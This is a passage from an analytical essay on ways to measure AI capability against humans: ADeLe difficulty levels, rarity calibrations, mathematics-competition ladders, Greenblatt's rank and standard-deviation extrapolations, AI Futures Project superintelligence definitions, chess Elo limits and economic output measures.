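| Program | New questions from familiar benchmarks | Questions from new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Levels only | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Word statistics | 0.81 | 0.48 |

The levels did as well as a specially trained language model on familiar benchmarks and better on new ones, so they contain information about difficulty that carries over between tests.

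But this success supports only the order of the levels. The program was a random forest, which makes its predictions using tests such as whether the logic level is above 3. If we relabelled levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 10, 50 and 1,000, it could use equivalent thresholds and make the same predictions. The results therefore can't show that each level is ten times as rare as the last, or that the steps are equal in any other sense.

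Zhou and colleagues also call the scales ratio scales, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3. They explain that on such a scale, doubling the level should halve the logarithm of the odds of success, but their own curve doesn't behave this way. For a model with an ability of 4, doubling the level from 2 to 4 reduces the log odds from a positive number to zero, not to half. Measured in numbers of people, going from level 3 to level 6 makes success 1,000 times as rare, not twice as rare.

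### From levels to numbers of people

In the preprint, knowledge levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education, and about one person in 10^(*L*−1) should be able to answer a question at level *L*. The general rule is that at least 95 percent of random samples of 10^*L* people should contain someone who answers correctly.

To turn the general rule into a success rate, let *p* be the share of people who can answer the question. The chance that everyone in a sample of *n* people fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the rule requires this to be at most 5 percent:

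(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *p* ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. With *n* = 10^*L*, the success rate at level *L* is about 3/10^*L*. A later paper on the same scales uses √10/10^*L*, or about 3.16/10^*L*. That rate is halfway, in orders of magnitude, between one person in 10^*L* and one in 10^(*L*−1), so the school-based rule differs from it by only half a level.

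| Level | Sample size | Success rate by the 95% rule | Success rate by the √10 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 32% |
| 2 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 1 in 316 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 3,200 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

The preprint defines a question's level as the "highest" number that satisfies the 95 percent rule, which must be a mistake. A larger sample is always more likely to contain someone who succeeds, so a question that satisfies the rule at level 3 also satisfies it at levels 4, 5 and 50. The definition works if "highest" is replaced with "lowest". In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) restate the rule without the word "highest".

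The success rates in the table are the designers' targets. GPT-4o rated the questions against the rubrics, and nobody had counted how many people could answer them.

### Calibrating the levels to the world's population

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how rare success at each level is. They collected questions from five sources that report how many people answered each correctly.

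- PISA: 64 questions for 15-year-olds in 57 countries
- TIMSS: 300 mathematics and science questions for pupils in grades 4 and 8
- ICAR: 25 questions from an open reasoning test, taken by large online samples
- UK Biobank: 13 reasoning questions for British adults aged 40 to 69
- ReliabilityBench: 401 questions answered by 189 residents of the United States and Britain

None of these groups represents the world, so Romero and colleagues asked five language models to convert the groups' results into estimates for everyone alive in 2025. In one PISA question, for example, 19 percent of pupils correctly calculated a man's walking speed from the length of his steps. The models received the question, this success rate and a description of the pupils, and had to estimate what percentage of all people would succeed, allowing for schooling, forgetting, age and health.

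Nobody knows the true answer for the world, so the researchers tested the method on a smaller problem. They gave the language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate of everyone who took the test. The simplest alternative is to use the subgroup's rate unadjusted.

| Test | Average error with a language model's adjustment | Average error with no adjustment |
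|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 6.8 points |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 points | 12.9 points |

Adjustment cut the error on ICAR by a third to a half, or slightly more. On TIMSS, two of the five models were marginally better than no adjustment and three were worse. The adjusted rates also ranked the TIMSS questions less accurately, with a correlation with the true rates of 0.53 to 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted rates. The method worked best for English-speaking and other Western countries. The correlation was close to zero for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

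This result is worrying for a method meant to cover the whole world, and the real task is harder than the test. Going from women to everyone who took ICAR is a much smaller step than going from 15-year-olds at school to a population that includes toddlers, farmers who left school at ten and people with dementia. When the language models made the larger extrapolation for ICAR, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the test takers' actual rates by 17 points on average, and those of xAI's Grok 3 by 34. The two models' estimates must therefore have differed from each other by at least about 17 points on average.

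The Policy Lab had access to the data from this project but judged extrapolating to the whole world "too fragile for now". It instead made a narrower comparison, using the measured results of 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 TIMSS questions, and placed a pupil at about the top 20 percent on the ADeLe scales. The best language models overtook this pupil between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of abilities that it could compare.

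### What level 3 means after calibration

Even with these doubts, the calibration shows how much depends on the assumption that each level is ten times as rare as the last. Romero and colleagues estimated a separate factor, called the base, for each ability. With a base of 5, each level is five times as rare as the one below. They estimated each base by averaging the estimated rarity of the questions at each level and fitting a straight line through the averages on a logarithmic scale.

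If we use the base alone, level 3 means one person in *B*³. This is about 1 in 33,000 for volume, with a base of 32, and 1 in 133 for knowledge, with a base of 5.1. The share of people who could answer a level 3 question would then differ by a factor of almost 250 between the two scales, even though ADeLe puts both questions at the same level.

This calculation exaggerates the difference because it assumes that everyone succeeds at level 0. The fitted lines start at different heights, and the last two columns below include these starting points in the calculation.

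| Scale | Base | Level 3, base alone | Level 3, full line | Level 5, full line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 710,000 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 310 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 133 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 7,100 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 33 |

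On the full lines, level 3 is about ten times as rare for volume as for knowledge, and level 5 is about 400 times as rare. A profile that shows a model at level 5 on both scales therefore makes two achievements of very different estimated rarity look equal.

The Volume scale also allows a comparison with time horizons, because above the lowest levels each step means about ten times as much human working time. If the base of 32 is right, 32 times fewer people can do a task that takes ten times as long, so one order of magnitude in time corresponds to about one and a half in rarity.

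The bases are rough estimates. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and the line for comprehension explains only 43 percent of the variation between them. For understanding other minds, the line sloped the wrong way, so harder questions appeared easier for people.

Guessing may also make some bases too low, because all the ICAR and UK Biobank questions are multiple choice. On a question with five possible answers, someone who knows nothing still has a 1 in 5 chance of being right, so success can't be rarer than that, however hard the question is.

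Better data could settle much of this. If 10,000 people chosen at random from the world's population attempted a question that 1 in 330 can answer, about 30 would succeed, which is enough to estimate the question's level to within about a tenth of a level. For a question that 1 in 33,000 can answer, getting even 100 successes would take 3.3 million people. The lower half of the ladder can be measured directly at a reasonable cost, but the upper half will probably always depend on extrapolation or on some way of finding the few who can succeed.

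### Whether the method is circular

Romero and colleagues argue that it isn't circular to define a scale using people and then place people on it. They compare this to taking the average length of a human foot as a unit. We can use that unit to measure individual feet, as well as tables and houses, without circularity because the average only fixes the unit.

The reply is right about the choice of reference, since a scale based on the world's population can still show that PISA pupils are above average in one ability and below average in another. But feet have a length before anyone chooses a unit, whereas on the rarity ladder the population determines both the unit and the distances between levels. If schools improved and ten times as many people could answer a question, it would drop a level even though the question itself hadn't changed. A change in the population would not alter the ratio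 of a table's length to a chair's.

The method's use of language models is also circular. GPT-4o set the difficulty levels, helped grade the answers and was one of the 15 models tested. Other language models then estimated how many people would succeed. If language models misjudge what people find hard in the same way, every stage may repeat the error. GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters is some protection, but those raters were five of the method's own developers, and they judged how demanding the questions were without measuring how many people could answer them.

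### The mathematics-competition ladder

Competitions are one way to avoid testing everyone to find the few who can succeed. The Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* uses them to build a ladder for mathematics. It divides the number of young Americans who reach each stage in a year by the country's 4.1 million annual births. It then finds the IQ that would be equally rare on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

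| Achievement | Americans per year | Rarity | Equivalent IQ | First AI system to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, a national competition | 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 | OpenAI's o1 (2024) |
| Place in the national olympiad team | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think (2025) |
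| Perfect score at the olympiad | 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0 (2026) |

The ladder's strengths are that its achievements are public, that people have actually done them, and that in 2026 the olympiad's official graders marked the AI systems by the same standard as the contestants. On these figures, AI went from matching one American in 600 to matching one in 8 million in about two years.

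But the ladder is based on how many people have succeeded, which understates how many could. Most teenagers never train for an olympiad or enter a qualifying round. Suppose that for everyone who gets a perfect score, 99 others would have done so with the same training and encouragement. Then about 1 in 80,000 people would have the talent, equivalent to an IQ of 163. The factor of 100 is made up, since nobody knows the true one. So 1 in 8 million is best read as a lower limit on the share of people who could get a perfect score, and the true share may be much larger.

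Some of the rarity also comes from the rules, which let every country send up to six contestants, whatever its size. A country with 6,000 births a year that sends a full team has one team member per 1,000 births, which would be equivalent to an IQ of 146 instead of 170. The two teams may differ in ability, but the 24-point gap comes from dividing the same six places by different numbers of births.

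Whether training should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer who needs a proof next week cares how many people can write it now, not how many could have learned to. Someone comparing intelligence cares more about what people could learn. The ADeLe knowledge scales raise the same problem, because few people can answer a graduate-level question partly because few study the subject.

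Converting the rarity to IQ only restates it in a more familiar unit. It adds no evidence, because no IQ test has measured anyone's mathematics at 177 by comparing them with 8 million others. It also turns equal tenfold steps in rarity into unequal steps in IQ. Going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 adds 16 points, while going from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million adds 7.

### Why rarity is not the size of an ability

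The steps differ because rarity depends on how an ability is distributed as well as on how much of it someone has. Height is a useful example because it has a true zero, so heights can be compared as ratios. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 178 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7. The tallest man in 1,000 is about 200 centimetres tall, and the tallest in a million is about 211. The second man's height is 1,000 times as rare as the first's, but he is only 6 percent taller.

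Wealth increases much faster with rarity than height does. If fortunes follow a Pareto curve, a common model for the very rich, with an exponent of 1.5, the richest person in a million has about 100 times as much money as the richest in 1,000. The same three orders of magnitude in rarity correspond to only 6 percent more height. We would need a scale of mathematical ability to know which case it resembles, and if we had one, we would hardly need to use rarity to compare people.

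Even a task that takes no ability can be one that few people can do. Perhaps one person in 8 billion can type in your email password, because nobody else knows it. A reader of the Canary Institute's post raised a similar problem with using mathematics problems to test for superintelligence. It can be easy to build a problem around a solution one already has, even if others would struggle to find that solution. The rarity of success is a useful sign of difficulty only when the people who fail have had a fair chance to succeed.

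The share of people who can answer each question also doesn't determine how rare it is to answer many of them. Suppose everyone has exactly one of 1,000 equally popular hobbies, and each hobby has a question that only its followers can answer. One person in 1,000 can answer each question, so every question belongs between levels 3 and 4. A model that answers 500 of them knows far more than any person, who can answer only one. Yet the model's ability also falls between 3 and 4, which might suggest that it is only about as good as the best person in 1,000. For broad knowledge, the level of the questions a model can answer may therefore greatly understate how unusual the model is.

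On the other hand, errors have a fairly small effect on the ladder because it counts in orders of magnitude. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two moves a question by only 0.3 of a level. Leaving out children, who are about a quarter of the world's population, would move most hard questions by little more than 0.1 of a level. Small disagreements about whom to count will seldom change the ranking of tasks several levels apart.

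### Where the ladder ends

On this ladder, Son's factor of 10,000 would be a modest achievement. Someone who can do what only one person in 10,000 can do has an equivalent IQ of 156, which is exceptional but well within the human range. Ten orders of magnitude would be impossible, because the world has only about 8 billion people. By the 95 percent rule, two or three living people could do a task at level 10.

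Above that point, the count is zero for every task. The Canary Institute mentions the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle before AI disproved it in 2026. Their failure doesn't show how far beyond people the answer was. Someone might have found it a year later, while another problem might be out of reach for any human mind, but the ladder gives both a count of zero.

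ADeLe's measurements become unreliable much earlier. According to the Policy Lab, at least one model has passed level 5 on every scale, but the test has no questions above level 5. When a model still gets most level-5 questions right, its ability has to be estimated by extending the curve of success rate against level. To keep the curve from running on indefinitely, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial result, a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half of the total weight. By their own rule, about four billion Earths would contain only one person who could do a level-20 task.

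A proposed second rubric would divide today's 5+ questions into levels from 5 to 10+, which would help to separate the best models. But its top level would be the last that anyone could reach, and a model's position above that would no longer measure how many people could do the same.

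## Measuring distance beyond the best humans

Most scales built on human performance stop at the best person, and some stop earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues anchor their AGI Score on a well-educated adult. Google DeepMind's 2023 levels end at Superhuman, which METR describes as outperforming 100 percent of skilled humans. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and one that he has no chance of beating would both be at that level.

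Measuring how far a system surpasses the best human requires extending a human scale beyond that person. Researchers have tried this with ranks, standard deviations, and the gap between the median professional and the best one. These units can give roughly similar measurements for people but vastly different ones for machines.

### The best of many Earths

In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt tried to work out what AI systems would gain from further progress once they matched the best human researchers. He published his guesses in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, on the blog of the AI safety group where he works. He measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra training compute. For each tenfold increase, he guessed that developers could get all of these at once:

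- 3 times as many copies of the system running in parallel
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals

Going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 100th best is a tenfold improvement in rank. Greenblatt supposes that a tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of progress anywhere in the top quarter of a profession. Since nobody ranks above the best person, he extends the scale by imagining more Earths. The best engineer across ten Earths would rank one order of magnitude above the best on ours, and the best across a million Earths would rank six orders of magnitude above.

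His main example is an increase in effective compute of six orders of magnitude, roughly what he expects in the first year after AI systems take over all the research at an AI company. Rank would then improve by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, which is about eight orders of magnitude. He expects the systems to start about as good as the 10th best AI researcher, and perhaps the 100th best person in similar professions, so they would finish about seven orders of magnitude above the best human in AI research and about six in the other professions.

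### Standard deviations above the median

Greenblatt prefers a different unit, the standard deviation, which measures how widely people are spread around the average. If ability in a profession follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the median is better than 84 percent of colleagues. Greenblatt guesses, with "huge error bars", that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, six orders of magnitude more effective compute would add about 7.2 standard deviations.

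In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. Outside AI research, the AI systems would start about 1 standard deviation below that person and finish about 6 above, which is about 11 above the median.

| Standard deviations above the median | How many people are this good | Position in a profession of 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | About 300,000th |
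| 3 | 1 in 740 | About 2,700th |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 63rd |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | Best of 2 Earths |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | Best of 500 Earths |
| 7 | 1 in 780 billion | Best of 400,000 Earths |
| 11 | 1 in 5 × 10²⁷ | Best of 3 × 10²¹ Earths |

Measured by rank, the same systems would only be the best of a million Earths, or about 7.1 standard deviations above the median. Both units start from the same guess about progress, but their final estimates differ by more than 15 orders of magnitude in the number of Earths.

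Within the human range they are much closer. For someone in the top 7 percent of a profession, moving up 1.2 standard deviations is a 20-fold improvement in rank, so the two guesses match. For the best person in the profession, the same 1.2 standard deviations is a 1,000-fold improvement. If *x* is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute and *a* is a constant, the share of people who are better than the AI falls roughly as

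10^(−*ax*) by rank, and 10^(−(*ax*)²) by standard deviations.

Doubling the progress therefore doubles the number of zeros in the first case and quadruples it in the second. We can't use data on people to determine which formula applies to a machine that is better than all of them.

At 11 standard deviations above the median, the Earths are also only a figure of speech. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends at 7 to 9, partly because of physical limits on the brain. If so, no number of Earths would produce a person at 11. He treats 11 as an extrapolation of whatever makes some people more capable than others. That is reasonable to try, but it means "1 in 5 × 10²⁷" no longer describes how rare such a person would be.

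### Where 1.2 standard deviations comes from

Greenblatt's main evidence is a comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on American exams. He converted each model's percentile among human test takers into standard deviations and took the difference.

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| SAT (college admission) | 0.5 |
| GRE, quantitative (graduate admission) | 1.0 |
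| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 |
| GRE, verbal | 1.4 |
| AP calculus | 1.9 |

GPT-4 was on average 1.2 standard deviations better than GPT-3.5. Greenblatt estimates that it had 10 to 30 times the effective compute, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude of effective compute. OpenAI's models also improved by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, both on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on the AIME mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar factor plausible between o1-preview and o1. He also says that the gaps between these models look more regular in standard deviations than in ranks.

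Two other comparisons give much higher rates. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th best human player to somewhat above the best. It gained perhaps 1.9 standard deviations for a little under three times the compute, or about 4 standard deviations per order of magnitude of compute. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Greenblatt notes that Go programs crossed the human range more slowly than this rate would predict.

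The other comparison uses brain size. People whose brains are one standard deviation (about 12 percent) larger score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 such steps, which would add 6 standard deviations. Other assumptions about how brain size relates to training compute reduce this to 3 or fewer. Greenblatt gives the comparison little weight, and it extrapolates a correlation found among brains of broadly similar size to brains ten times as large.

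Estimates from these sources range from 1 to 6 standard deviations per order of magnitude, which would mean a gain of 6 to 36 standard deviations over six orders of magnitude. Greenblatt's 7.2 is near the bottom of that range because he trusts the results from language models most.

Near the top of the human range, he expects standard deviations to overestimate the speed of progress and ranks to be more accurate. Above that range, he expects ranks to underestimate how fast progress will be. For example, he considers the best Go program that developers could train today with 10²⁵ operations. He estimates that it would be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute above the point where programs first beat the best human, and he believes it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

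This counts against ranks only if the program's lead is towards the lower end of that estimate. If each order of magnitude takes 20 times as many Earths, about 7 orders of magnitude would reach the best player from a billion Earths, and 8 would reach the best from 26 billion. He may be right to be confident that the program would win easily, but he is relying on intuition about players who don't exist.

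### Copies, speed and quality

Greenblatt's list for each tenfold increase contains three kinds of improvement, and only the change in rank makes an individual system better at its work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* explains. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and is especially good at tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.

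A claim that AI is "a million times" as capable as a person can rest on copies and speed alone. Greenblatt guesses that when AI systems first take over AI research, a company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, which multiplies to the labour of a million researchers. Each copy would be about as good as the 10th best human AI researcher, so none of the six orders of magnitude comes from being better than the best people. Only a factor of 5 in the speed estimate comes from faster thinking. Greenblatt multiplies it by 3 for working all hours, 2 for better coordination and 2 for adjusting how much compute goes into each piece of work, then rounds the resulting 60 down to 50.

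He estimates that six more orders of magnitude of effective compute would allow about 20 million copies to run at 200 times human speed, equivalent to the labour of 4 billion people. This is 4,000 times as much labour as before, again without counting any gain in quality.

How much a million workers' labour achieves depends on how much of it comes from running more copies and how much from running each copy faster. Suppose a project takes one person 1,000 hours, and 100 of those hours are steps that must happen one after another.

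| Workforce | Total labour | Time for the project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 1,000 hours | 1 |
| A million people | 1 million | Just over 100 hours | 10 |
| 20,000 copies at 50 times the speed | 1 million | Just over 2 hours | 500 |
| One copy at a million times the speed | 1 million | 3.6 seconds | 1 million |

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", gives a rough rule for programming. Multiplying the amount of parallel labour by some factor helps about as much as multiplying speed by the factor's square root. By this rule, 20,000 copies are worth a 141-fold speedup. Since each copy is also 50 times as fast, the total speedup is about 7,000-fold, more than two orders of magnitude less than the million obtained by multiplying 20,000 by 50.

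More copies can sometimes make up for lower quality. If each attempt at a problem has a one in a million chance of success, a million independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of solving it, provided somebody can recognise the right answer. But attempts by copies of the same model are not independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, and running it a million times on those tasks would probably not have helped much.

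The AI Futures Project has separated quality from quantity in its definitions. Its earlier definition of a superhuman AI researcher required the equivalent of 30 times as many of a project's best researchers, each working 30 times as fast, which is 900 times the labour with no increase in quality. The current definition only requires matching the productivity of the best researchers, using no more than a fixed share of the company's compute.

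### The gap from the median to the best

"AI 2027", in a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, describes a fictional AI system called Agent-5. In AI research, each copy surpasses the greatest human genius by twice the gap between that genius and an ordinary scientist at a leading AI laboratory. The passage therefore measures capability in units of the gap between an ordinary professional and the best one. This comparison is for a single copy of Agent-5, and the scenario has 400,000 of them.

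One advantage of this unit is that people have some experience of it. Someone who has worked with both a median researcher and an outstanding one has seen the gap, while nobody has met the best researcher from a million Earths. The unit also doesn't require a true zero point, so an interval scale is enough.

Greenblatt uses it to check his other estimates. Suppose AI systems take two years to get from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of the best few researchers, and then make another five years' worth of progress. They would then be above the best researchers by 2.5 times the gap between those researchers and the median employee. If the median employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field and the best few are 4.5 above it, that gap is 3 standard deviations, so the AI systems would be 7.5 standard deviations above the best researchers. This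 is close to the 7.2 he got from effective compute.

The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the two-year figure is an assumption and he equates five years of progress with six orders of magnitude of effective compute. He also warns that progress in those two years may have been unusually fast because AI was already speeding up the research. If crossing the gap would have taken three years at the older pace, the same five years of progress would cover 1.7 gaps, or 5 standard deviations.

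The AI Futures Project has turned the gap into formal levels.

| Level | Definition | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Can "fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete" | Order |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Above the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher | Distance |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" | Order |
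| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Above the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Distance |

To measure a gap, the AI Futures Project imagines drawing endless researchers from parallel Earths, finds what share of them the AI would beat, and converts this share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With *s* for the result, an AI system reaches the SIAR level when

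*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 · (*s*(best) − *s*(median)).

The unit is therefore standard deviations again, and the level a SIAR must reach depends on the size of the group. It has to be three times as far above the median as the best researcher is. In a project with 100 researchers, the best is one in 100, or 2.3 standard deviations above the median, which puts a SIAR at 7.0, or 1 in 700 billion. In a project with 1,000 researchers, the best is at 3.1 and a SIAR is at 9.3, or about 1 in 10²⁰. If the smaller project hired 900 more researchers of the same general standard, the level required would become about eight orders of magnitude rarer.

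The AI Futures Project deals with this problem in its definition of ASI. It uses "median professional" to mean the median if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job, rather than the median of actual professionals. This specifies the group, but nobody can observe how good those people would have become.

Even with the comparison group fixed, the meaning of "twice as far above the best as the best is above the median" depends on the scale. In a field of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so an ASI would be at 15, or 1 in 3 × 10⁵⁰. Measured by rank, the best person is six orders of magnitude above the median, so an ASI would be another twelve above the best, or 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸. A judge with a sense of the human gap might still recognise a second gap of similar size, but by looking at the work rather than by applying the formula.

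### The forecasts that use these levels

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a SAR will likely arrive in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of a TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They say a company with a SAR would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could hire the world's best researchers in its place. They describe a TED-AI as able to automate all white-collar work.

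Lifland and colleagues' largest single piece of evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

SAR and TED-AI are defined by rank, so one could check whether a system had reached them without deciding how large a standard deviation of research ability is. Forecasts of when a system will reach them depend more on distances in ability. One forecasting method extrapolates "research taste", which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line. In an earlier comparison of two forecasters, the AI Futures Project found that lowering the assumed rate at which AI improves at research taste from 3.0 to 2.1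 lengthened the time from fully automated coding to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and he points out that it can't show whether AI systems would then master everything else. Progress in other fields might depend on data that laboratories can't collect quickly. His objection seems right, since the AI Futures Project itself calls its model's translation from AI research to general ability "very rough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50 percent, though not far below.

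### What extra ability is worth

Even when a distance in ability is validly measured, the difference in results can be large or small. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a system 11 standard deviations above the median would get the same results as they do. Forecasting has a ceiling too. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, no forecaster can do better on average than to say 70 percent.

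Greenblatt expects steep diminishing returns of this kind in some domains but sees the opposite among AI researchers, where the best get much more out of the same computing power than the median. The AI Futures Project estimates how many times as valuable a top researcher's chosen experiments are as a median researcher's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland raised his estimate of this ratio from 3.7 to 4, while Brendan Halstead estimated 4.35.

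To combine this ratio with Greenblatt's distances, suppose the top researcher is one in 1,000, or 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and every further 3.1 standard deviations quadruples the value of the chosen experiments again. A system 11 standard deviations above the median would then choose experiments worth about 140 times as much as the median researcher's, and about 15 times as much as those of the best person in a field of 2 million, who is 5 standard deviations above the median. So a system with a rarity of 1 in 5 × 10²⁷ would have an advantage of little more than one order of magnitude over the best human.

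The true advantage could be much larger or smaller. Greenblatt warns that diminishing returns may set in just beyond the human range without showing up within it. A ceiling in one domain might also limit the system less than expected, because it could find another route to its goal when one skill stops helping.

### Chess engines and the ceiling of winning odds

The best chess engines no longer lose to people, so they show how odds of winning work as a measure beyond the best humans. If an engine wins 1,000 games in a row, its observed odds are infinite, but we can only conclude with 95 percent confidence that its true odds are at least 333 to 1, a lead of about 1,000 Elo points. After 10,000 straight wins, that minimum would rise to about 1,400 points even if the engine hadn't improved, because it had played more games.

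Chess engines are better than the best humans partly because they find moves no person would. But losing a game at this level usually takes a clear mistake, and engines hardly ever make one. Once one side has stopped making mistakes, the odds of winning depend almost entirely on whether the other side makes them. Avoiding mistakes is certainly part of being good at chess, but it is less clear that it should count for nearly everything.

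Two top engines pose the reverse problem, because they mostly draw. If the better one wins 2 games in 100 and draws the rest, it scores 51 percent, a lead of only 7 Elo points. Tournament organisers therefore start the games from unbalanced positions and let each engine play both sides. If the better engine then wins half of its games from the favoured side and draws all the others, it scores 62.5 percent and leads by 89 points. Both leads are correct, but the second comes from positions that an engine would rarely reach from the normal starting position.

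The gap between the median and the best human is no better as a measure in chess. On AI Impacts' ratings, the best program of 2020 was 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882. That lead is about half the 1,382-point gap between Carlsen and the average player. If we instead take a typical grandmaster, rated 2,500, as the median professional, the lead is 1.8 times the gap. Either way, a program that people cannot beat falls short of the "twice the gap" standard for superintelligence when measured in Elo points.

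If the average player is the median, a program would need a rating of about 5,650 to qualify. Carlsen could then draw at most about one game in 4 million against it, and win none. Even perfect play might not achieve that, because chess is probably a draw when neither side makes a mistake, and a strong player will occasionally get through a game without one.

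## Comparing by output and money

All the ways of measuring distance beyond the best human need a scale of ability, but counting the work a system completes does not need one. Ten repaired programs are ten times as many as one, and $1,000 of finished work is worth ten times as much as $100. These quantities have a true zero and, unlike time horizons, they add up across tasks. People also care about them directly, since employers pay for work rather than ability.

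Output therefore gives "ten times" a clear meaning, but it depends on several things besides ability. For an AI system that does one kind of job,

output per hour = copies × attempts per hour per copy × success rate × value of a success.

Running more copies of a system, or running it faster, can multiply its output even if it is hardly more capable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. If the score is the share of tasks completed, Astra completes 2.1 times as many tasks per hour, but its success rate is only 1.1 times as high.

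### The case for money

Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad yardsticks for AI. What a customer will pay for a better model shows how much the upgrade is worth to that customer, though not how much more capable the model is. Economic results also need less interpretation. People can reasonably ask whether it matters that a capability index has reached 300, but hardly anyone would ask that about a doubling of unemployment.

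He cautions that the choice of economic measure matters a lot, because the revenue and investment of AI companies have grown roughly exponentially while any effect on employment is hard to detect. He also notes that subsidised prices can inflate demand, as can AI companies that finance their own customers, and that a capable system's earnings depend partly on how quickly people adopt it and what else they need to use it.

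The price of an AI system's work can change while the system stays the same. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, so an unchanged model might earn a thirteenth as much per task a year later. Revenue can even fall while output rises. If AI cuts the price of translating a page from $100 to $10 and customers order three times as many pages, spending on translation falls by 70 percent.

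### Small differences in skill, large differences in pay

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how slightly better performers can earn far more than their rivals. If two singers can each fill a hall of 1,000 seats, they earn about the same, even if most listeners slightly prefer one of them. Once they can sell recordings, nearly everyone may buy the preferred singer's, and she might earn 100 times as much as her rival, although neither sings any differently than before.

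AI models resemble recordings in that a developer can sell the same model to millions of customers, so a slight lead could win most of a market. Price limits this effect, though. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, note that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2, so a cheaper and weaker model can keep plenty of customers.

### Programmers with and without AI

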